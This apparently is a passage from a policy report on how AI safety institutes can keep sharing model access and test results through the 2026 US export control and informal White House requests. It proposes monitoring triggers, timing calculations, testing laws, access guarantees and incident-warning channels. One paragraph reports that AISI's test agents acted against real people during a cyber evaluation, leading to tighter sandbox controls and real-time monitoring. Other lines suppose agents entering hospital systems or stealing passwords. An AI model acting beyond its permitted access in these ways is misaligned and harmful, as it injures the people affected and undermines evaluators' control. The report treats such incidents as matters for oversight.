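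CAISI has much less money and no permanent director, and the June executive order gave the NSA a leading role in examining new models. The American government as a whole probably knows more about unreleased models than it did in 2024, but CAISI's share of that knowledge may have shrunk. A foreign institute that asks CAISI for a result may therefore be asking the wrong agency.

The advantage also fades quickly, at least for hacking skills. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lag closed ones only briefly, so a secret finding about a closed model may describe a capability that anyone can get in a downloadable model about half a year after the closed model's launch. Other testers are also gaining access. The Next Web reported in September that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had begun testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, though it did not have Mythos 5.1.

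The Network's structure has changed more than its membership. It has a new name, a British coordinator and a programme centred on measurement, but a comparison published in November still covered ten members. Thurnherr expected that some members might withdraw. The United States instead stayed in the Network but did not take part in two joint tests, which an official who checked only the list of members would have missed.

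Institutes still depend on company goodwill, although British policy on whether to change this has shifted back and forth. When AISI was still the AI Safety Institute, the government promised to put it on a statutory footing and consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In October 2026 ministers proposed the clause that would let them inspect AI companies. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps. On 5 December the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, Blaise Metreweli, called for independent testing before release to become an established requirement. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing, arguing that Britain could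 lose access to foreign technology if it passed such a law.

The October clause may survive this, because a power to inspect a company is different from a rule that every model must pass through a tester before launch. For now, however, AISI has to work on the basis that it can lose a developer's trust. Even the old promise to put AISI on a statutory footing was meant to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, so it might not have given AISI the power to compel them.

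Thurnherr's list omits permission from the developers' own government, the condition that changed most abruptly in 2026. According to The Straits Times, the October reversal allows American developers to give AISI early access but doesn't require them to. AISI therefore needs both the White House's permission and the company's consent, and it can lose either one while keeping the other.

### Signs and triggers

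The continuous monitoring that Thurnherr urged is impractical if it means constantly reconsidering every decision. An institute could instead name one official to keep a dated log of political changes, and agree in advance which changes reopen which decisions. The official who approved an exchange would then decide whether it should continue. The proposal in the table follows this approach and uses Thurnherr's three classes, but it does not come from her or from any institute.

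| Sign | Who watches it | Change that reopens a decision | What to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate texts | Policy officer | A government adds or removes a task that concerns foreign partners | Gray-area information |
| Budgets | Policy officer | A partner loses the staff who test models or protect secrets | Detailed methods and high-trust information |
| Senior appointments | Head of international work | The person who agreed to an exchange leaves | High-trust information covered by personal understandings |
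| Licensing rules and export controls | Lawyer | A government imposes, changes or lifts a restriction | Model access and results on unreleased models, the same day |
| Agreements | Head of international work and lawyer | An agreement lapses, or a new one changes who may receive material | Everything the agreement covers |
| Summit declarations | Foreign ministry contact | A partner refuses to sign or leaves a group | Nothing yet; check the other signs |
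| Model documentation | Testing staff | A usual tester is missing | Plans that depend on pre-release results |

Nothing in the table routinely requires a review of decisions about the "no brainers", such as testing software and definitions of an incident. Those decisions would need review only if a new law covered these items. This keeps the work manageable, because most of what institutes exchange through the Network is of this kind.

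Summit declarations get the weakest response because they have been poor predictors of what institutes share. The United States rejected global governance of AI at the United Nations in September 2026, and within three weeks newspapers reported that the US had restored AISI's access. Changes in licensing rules get the fastest response because they can suddenly make a lawful exchange an offence.

Officials can schedule some checks in advance because some political changes have known dates. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported on 5 October that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Counted from that day, the deadline falls at the start of February 2027. A foreign institute could plan to review its high-trust exchanges with American partners then, and also around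 the G20 summit in November. The same schedule should cover agreements with companies. For example, AISI has signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and its partners have reason to ask whether the terms affect what it may share.

Model documentation is useful because anyone can read it. Developers publish a system card, a technical report on how they built and tested a model, with most major releases. Anthropic's card for the Mythos preview has a section on external testing, the natural place to look for the names of outside testers. Reading cards systematically doesn't require access to the models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research organisation Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and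 verifiable the reporting is.

A card can mislead a reader who looks at nothing else. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 describes direct access as limited to "vetted individuals and organizations". The launch announcement, which Stan quotes, said the model was available only to American organisations, a restriction that would matter far more to a foreign institute. A card also comes out with the model, which is too late to fix a plan for testing before release. And a tester's name may be missing for several reasons, including that the tester was busy with something else.

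Some rules are unpublished, such as the American framework described in CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials abroad can't check the text for changes, so they have to watch for effects, such as a model arriving later than its developer said it would. When that happens, the best response is to call the developer and then the American partner.

### An illustration of the timing

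How often an institute should check depends on how long interruptions last. Suppose it checks every T days and an interruption of d days is equally likely to begin on any day. The chance that at least one check falls within the interruption is

$$P = \frac{d}{T} \quad \text{if } d < T, \qquad P = 1 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

The June directive lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, and Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, also reports that the two models were unavailable for 18 days. If political conditions are checked every 90 days, the chance that a check falls during an 18-day interruption is 18/90, or 20%. The table also gives two estimates for the September interruption.

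| Days between checks | June, 18 days | September, if 17 days | September, if 40 days |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 | 20% | 19% | 44% |
| 30 | 60% | 57% | 100% |
| 14 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An institute that reviewed political conditions quarterly would still have learned of the June directive, but probably too late to hold back a document, warn a partner or rearrange a test while the directive was in force. Even an institute that checked fortnightly, though certain to catch an 18-day interruption, would learn of it seven days after it began on average, and nearly 14 days after in the worst case.

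The legal order was in force for 18 days. AISI's own interruption probably lasted longer, because Mythos 5 returned more slowly to international partners.

The September request and its withdrawal are harder to date because the White House published neither. The 17 days that Cavanaugh and Camilleri use are the time between two press reports, and the 40 days run from the launch of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to the second report.

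AISI separately paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents acted against real people during a test. It used the pause to tighten controls on internet access, monitor tests in real time and redesign them. It could resume most evaluation work only around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If the political interruption began on 1 September, it overlapped with the pause for about a month. A partner that received no new hacking results from AISI in September could easily have blamed Washington for a delay that AISI had chosen for safety reasons.

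The formula also works only if whoever makes the check recognises an interruption. Recognising one was easy in June, when Anthropic announced the directive the day it arrived, and much harder in early September. A fixed schedule also wastes effort in quiet months, because checking every 14 days means 26 reviews a year, most of which would find nothing.

Event triggers work better than scheduled checks because the change itself prompts the review. An institute that had made "a new export control" a trigger would have reopened its decisions on 12 or 13 June with a single review, about a week earlier than fortnightly checks would on average. Triggers fail when nobody outside government knows that anything has happened, so some fixed reviews are still needed.

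A second calculation shows how the two work together. If triggers catch a share q of interruptions, and fixed checks catch the rest at the rate above, the total chance is

$$P = q + (1-q)\frac{d}{T}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the triggers catch half of all interruptions (q = 0.5). For an 18-day interruption, quarterly checks plus triggers would catch 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%. Monthly checks alone would catch the same share but require three times as many scheduled reviews. This calculation may overstate what the quarterly checks add, since an interruption secret enough to escape the triggers may escape the quarterly review too. Scheduling some of the fixed reviews shortly before expected model launches would help, because a lost week does the most harm then.

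### Objections to constant monitoring

Monitoring takes staff time, and most institutes are small. If keeping the log took one official half a day every two weeks, it would use 13 working days a year, about 6% of that person's time. This seems manageable, but the reviews that follow a trigger would take longer and need senior staff. Small institutes would need fewer reviews, because most hold little high-trust information and can limit monitoring to the two or three partners that supply it. They can also rely on public comparisons such as Simula's instead of reading every card.

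Overreaction is a more serious worry. An institute that cancelled its exchanges on 13 June would have had to rebuild them in July, perhaps after a new round of approvals. An institute must stop when a legal restriction requires it, but after other changes it usually has a choice, and it can pause a sensitive exchange without ending it. The pause should lapse on a set date unless somebody renews it. The lifting of a restriction should also trigger a check, so that a pause does not continue after the reason for it has gone.

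Institutes can also overreact by guessing at motives. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, one commentator blamed Washington's view of AI as a security asset, while Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested on X that Britain's regulation of online speech was the problem. An institute that acted on either theory might have changed its policy unnecessarily. Institutes would do better to wait for a second sign, such as a cancelled meeting or an unanswered request, before treating a speech or a rumour as evidence that the relationship has changed.

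An institute also can't take back what it has already sent, however closely it monitors politics. Checks are therefore most valuable for things it supplies repeatedly, such as model access and regular briefings. For a single document, the time to check is just before sending it. The sender also has to consider how the partner is likely to behave for as long as the material stays sensitive. AISI's measurements suggest that a score on hacking skills stays sensitive for roughly half a year. A method of making a biological weapon never becomes safe to disclose, so even a very friendly government's next election is relevant.

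The hardest objection to answer is that constantly reviewing a partnership may itself damage it. Chatham House argued that Washington's rapid changes in June undermined trusted cooperation, and a partner that expects a new decision every two weeks may start to withhold its own information. But the damage in June came from decisions that surprised allies, and an institute can review a partnership often and still rarely change its decision. It could give partners the list of triggers in advance, let exchanges continue unless one occurs, and, if it pauses them, say when it will decide again. Some partners would still dislike knowing that the arrangement was conditional, and an institute with one indispensable partner might reasonably review less often to keep that partner's confidence.

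## Which arrangements could keep information moving when politics change?

An institute that monitors politics carefully will soon know when it has lost access to a model or a partner, but monitoring won't prevent the loss. Researchers, campaigners and politicians have proposed five arrangements that might prevent such losses or limit the damage. The table shows how each one holds up against the two shocks of 2026: the June export control, which legally bound Anthropic, and the September request, which had no legal force.

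| Proposal | Binding export control | Informal request to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right to test models | Fails | May hold if the developer needs British customers |
| Access guarantee between governments | Holds if it exempts the institute and Washington keeps its word | Holds only if it also covers informal requests |
| Publishing low-risk material by default | Holds | Holds |
| Channels for incidents and warnings | Mostly holds | Holds for reports from victims and testers |
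| Specialisation | Holds for work on released models | Holds for work on released models |

The first two proposals mainly protect the supply of models from companies to institutes. The others protect what institutes publish or tell each other.

### A legal right to test models

A testing law would require developers to give AISI new models before launch and let the government punish those that refused. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, called for mandatory independent testing after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. According to The Next Web, he wrote that an institute "has no teeth" if it relies on developers to volunteer their models.

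British ministers proposed a clause in October that comes close to this. According to Smith, it would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require developers to test their models, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. A developer could fall under the law as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data centre used one of its models. The law might therefore cover a developer because of an old model, before anyone in Britain had used its new one.

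Even so, a British law could not by itself give AISI access to an unreleased model held in the United States. Suppose a Californian company keeps such a model on servers in Texas, and AISI demands access. British officials could fine the company's London office or bar its products from the British market, but they could not enter the data centre, and American courts do not normally enforce other countries' penalties. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wants statutory powers, acknowledges that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models.

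If Washington had also imposed an export control, the company would have to break either British or American law. Its senior staff, its servers and most of its money are in the United States, so it would almost certainly obey Washington and accept the British penalty.

An informal request from Washington leaves the company more choice than a binding order would. A developer that wanted to work with AISI could tell the White House that British law required it to. A reluctant one would have to weigh losing American goodwill against losing British customers. But a ban on sales is a weak threat when a company does not plan to sell the model widely. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, so British ministers would have had to threaten to ban sales of its other products. Washington could also turn its request into a binding order.

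The law would be more useful when a company is the one that wants to stop cooperating. A developer that resented a damaging finding could no longer simply stop sending models to AISI.

Opponents of compulsory testing fear that developers would launch later in Britain or not at all, and the business secretary rejected it in December for the same reason. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. She blames regulatory friction. The higher EU figure fits her explanation, but Britain had no testing law when those delays occurred, so the figures don't show how much difference such a law would make.

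The government has supported both sides of this argument. In August, AI minister Kanishka Narayan defended voluntary testing without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek. Two months later, he said in a statement to Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks of their own models (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

A testing law would have the most force in the developer's own country. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggested that national regulators could eventually decide whether a high-risk model may launch, based on tests by bodies such as the AI safety institutes. Under this proposal, an international agency, which might grow out of the Network, would check that countries enforced similar rules. Countries without an approved system could not import the most advanced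 chips.

This would give governments a strong reason to take part, but the countries that control the chips would hold most of the power. Britain could not use the threat against the United States, and an American president who disliked the agency could withdraw from it. Belfield expected such institutions to take years or decades to build.

### Access guarantees between governments

In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) propose that Britain negotiate with Washington instead of trying to compel American companies. They argue that Britain can afford its own testers and computers to run existing models, but cannot match the leading developers. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain will therefore still need American models, and the remaining danger is mainly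 diplomatic.

One proposal is for governments to promise each other continued access to frontier AI, much as they do for energy and defence equipment. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) describes this as negotiating between governments "rather than through commercial contracts". A contract with Anthropic would have been of little use in June, because the company could not lawfully have honoured it.

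The proposed guarantee has four parts, and none of them was in place in June:

- **Published criteria.** The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. Allies had no published rule to consult.
- **Advance consultation.** The directive took effect before allied governments could object.
- **Exemptions for allies.** It initially covered every foreign national.
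- **Remedies.** Foreign customers who lost access usually had no claim against anyone.

An exemption would probably help AISI most. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, but it could easily have kept a list of AISI's testers. Washington showed that narrow exemptions were possible in its second letter, on 26 June, which exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski want companies to build such schemes in advance for allied cyber agencies, operators of essential services and incident responders. They do not name testing institutes, so governments would need to add them.

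The September request would be harder for the guarantee to cover. If it mentioned only export controls, the White House could keep its promise and still call OpenAI with a similar request. The guarantee would have to apply to any request by a government office that delays an ally's access. The existing agreement between the British and American institutes includes shared model access, according to Donelan's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, but it did not stop the White House from making the September request.

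A change of government is the greatest danger to a guarantee. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and gave 18 close allies preferential treatment. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect, so those allies had a published American rule in their favour for only about four months. A treaty might last longer, but the Senate would have to approve it, and a president could still argue that an emergency justified breaking it.

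Satellite navigation is another discouraging precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances about AI may be even less credible, because the models belong to private companies with duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

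Allies may also have to give something in exchange for a guarantee. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for closer access to American technology. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent countries to use whatever leverage they have, such as the Netherlands' control of the machines that make advanced chips. Britain has no comparable monopoly, but it can offer AISI's testing.

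Woodward and Rogoyski consider the objection that the June directive may prove to be an aberration, which would make a costly guarantee unnecessary. They reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have tried it. RUSI also warned that the directive might be only the beginning. The September request, which became public four weeks after the Surrey paper, supports their view, although Washington had by then chosen a different tool.

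### Publishing low-risk material by default

An institute that publishes by default releases its low-risk material unless someone gives a good reason to withhold it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) already does much of this. It released its Inspect testing framework in 2024, and that November it announced that it was making dozens of ready-made tests public under the name Inspect Evals. It was also running confidential tests on unreleased models at the time, so it could evidently share its tools without sharing every result.

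Published tools remain available after both shocks because nobody has to grant access to them again. Once the Japanese institute has downloaded Inspect, it has its own copy of the British software, which neither the June directive nor the September request could remove. If a future British government closed AISI, other institutes could keep using the software and improve it themselves.

A government would probably struggle to control software of this kind, judging by US efforts to control encryption. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source code, and the US government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000.

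Published tools need maintenance because tests become outdated as models improve. A foreign institute that relied on AISI to write new tests would suffer if ministers cut the work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the standard for public bodies, non-profits and companies, but only with sustained government support. Wider use would also increase the number of people able to maintain it without AISI.

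Inspect does not give an institute access to unreleased models, so after either shock its users would have to test released ones. Open-weight models are the safest choice, provided the institute keeps its own copy. In July 2026, Washington was reported to be considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to store the weights instead of relying on a website or a hosted service that someone could shut down. They also note that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so a small institute might have a copy it could not use.

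Few people object to publishing testing software. Disagreement is more likely over which test questions count as low-risk, since AISI has good reason to keep its most revealing ones secret.

### Channels for incidents and warnings

Institutes could agree in advance on whom to call after an incident, what to report and how quickly. *Safer together* recommends that members of the Network prepare arrangements for sharing data, running joint tests and communicating in an emergency. Partners would then not have to negotiate permission during an emergency, such as an AI agent gaining access to a hospital's computers.

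*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Information and incident sharing ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Plans for responding to incidents ranked third in cost-effectiveness. Some of the researchers work for a company that sells security tests and could profit from several of their recommendations, but they do not list incident sharing among these. The sharing proposal mainly concerns companies and their own governments, so it is weaker evidence for channels between countries.

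Institutes can usually still send warnings when model access is restricted. If AISI learned that agents built on a model were stealing passwords, it could tell Canada's institute without giving anyone access to the model. A broader export control might also cover technical details, such as the exact method of attack. AISI could then leave out the method but still share when the attack happened, which systems it affected and the steps needed to stop the agent.

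The White House could stop warnings at their source by informally asking American developers not to speak to any foreign government until US agencies had finished investigating. A channel that also took reports from victims and foreign testers would be much harder to close. The Australian government, for example, could report what an OpenAI model had done inside its health statistics service even if OpenAI said nothing. Woodward and Rogoyski also propose protecting developers from legal liability for disclosing incidents, which would remove one reason to stay silent.

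Incident reporting has unusually wide political support. Trump's task force wants developers to report security incidents, the United States and China have agreed to create a channel, and the Commons committee lists the lack of mandatory reporting as one of its ten gaps. Narayan announced in October that Britain would set up a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. Telecompaper reports that an amendment of 19 October would help the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring.

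Governments may support the idea only while the details are vague. A company will want a narrow definition of an incident, and a ministry may not want to tell foreigners that its systems were open to attack. The October proposals would also limit which countries Britain may share information with. If the limit covered warnings, Britain could not promptly alert Japan or Kenya to a danger already inside their networks. Parliament could solve this with an exception for urgent warnings, which people could request in the planned consultation on the detailed rules.

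A channel also cannot stop a government from withholding information as leverage, as the United States did when it suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine in 2025. A country with several partners in the channel is more likely to still receive a warning from one of them.

### Specialisation

If each institute became the best at something, the others would have a reason to keep working with it. *Safer together* suggests that some institutes might concentrate on responding to incidents and others on technical tests. The institutes would then compete less for scarce staff and money. They could also accept one another's results, so a developer would not have to go through the same test in ten countries.

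Specialising does not by itself give an institute access to models. An institute that specialised in testing unreleased American models would lose access to them under either shock. Singapore's work on applications and Asian languages would continue, because its testers can use products already on sale. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI specialise in subjects such as verification and ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Much of this work could continue without early access to models.

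Mutual dependence may not deter a government from cutting off a partner, because the officials who make that decision may not be the ones who bear the loss. CAISI would probably miss AISI's results, but the September request that interrupted the exchange came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which would not have had to do without them. Specialisation would deter such officials only if CAISI could make the White House care about its losses.

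As with intelligence services, specialisation also makes a cut more damaging, as *Safer together* acknowledges. Institutes could reduce this danger by having at least two of them cover each critical subject. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being unavailable when needed. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 1%. But if both depend on the same American model, a single export control could make both unavailable, and the chance of losing both might remain close to 10%. The second institute should therefore have different political ties and sources of models, which would use up some of the savings that made specialisation attractive.

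### Should governments remain free to stop?

All five arrangements are meant to keep information moving, but sometimes it is right to stop sharing. A partner may suffer a leak, pass a law that sends confidential results to a regulator, or start using the results for something the sender considers illegal. Britain withheld intelligence about suspected drug boats for this last reason. It might never have shared that intelligence if an agreement had prevented it from stopping.

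This is a good argument against unconditional duties to share, but a much weaker one for unlimited discretion, because a government can keep the right to stop sharing and still agree to state its reason, warn its partner and review the decision.

Heeding Keegan McBride's warning against relying on AISI beyond the next two years would change Britain's priorities more. If Washington sees its lead in AI as a security asset, a British testing law might look like an attempt to take some of that lead, and an American guarantee might last only as long as the administration that signed it. Britain would do better to invest in work that doesn't need American permission.

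Events so far have only partly supported his prediction. Washington restored AISI's access within weeks, and the institute tested Mythos 5.2 before its launch. But the prediction covers years, so a few weeks of restored access can't refute it. His advice can be sensible even if the prediction proves too gloomy, because Britain can prepare for another interruption without expecting one.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, which developers could fix before the public or criminals reached them. Giving up early access would remove that chance, because testing after launch comes too late. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn that AISI could overstretch its technical staff if it took on too much new work. A reasonable compromise would be to keep testing unreleased models whenever developers provide them, but make sure that AISI's staff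 and its foreign partners have other useful work when developers don't.

### Notice periods and expiry dates

Notice periods could reconcile some of these interests. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that customers seek notice and transition terms in their contracts with AI companies, but a company can't give notice if its government forbids it. For institutes, the governments themselves would have to agree to notice periods.

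Suppose Britain and the United States had agreed to give testers at each other's institutes 14 days' notice before cutting off their access. On 12 June Washington could still have cut off the public immediately, but AISI would have kept access until 26 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, so AISI would have been without it for five days instead of 19. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after the model's release, so two weeks might have been enough to finish a similar test. American officials might worry that even a few testers could leak something dangerous, so the agreement could allow an immediate stop when there is such a risk, provided a senior official confirmed it in writing.

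An expiry date would help more with open-ended restrictions. Each request to hold back a model could lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed it. If the September interruption began with Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, then without a renewal it would have ended on 1 October, ten days before the press reported the reversal. American agencies would still have had as much time as the June executive order allows for early access.

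Sharing agreements could have expiry dates too. A minister who would refuse a permanent commitment might accept one for two years, and could later let it lapse without publicly accusing an ally of anything. The partner would know how long it could plan for. But a hostile or distracted government could end the cooperation by doing nothing. Agreements on incident warnings should therefore renew automatically unless one side objects, while agreements on access to unreleased models could require a new decision to renew. The duty to protect material already received should continue after either kind of agreement ends.

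None of these limits would work on a request the partner doesn't know about. So the agreement would also have to require each government to tell the other's institute whenever it asked a developer to hold back a model, and to give the date the request would expire.
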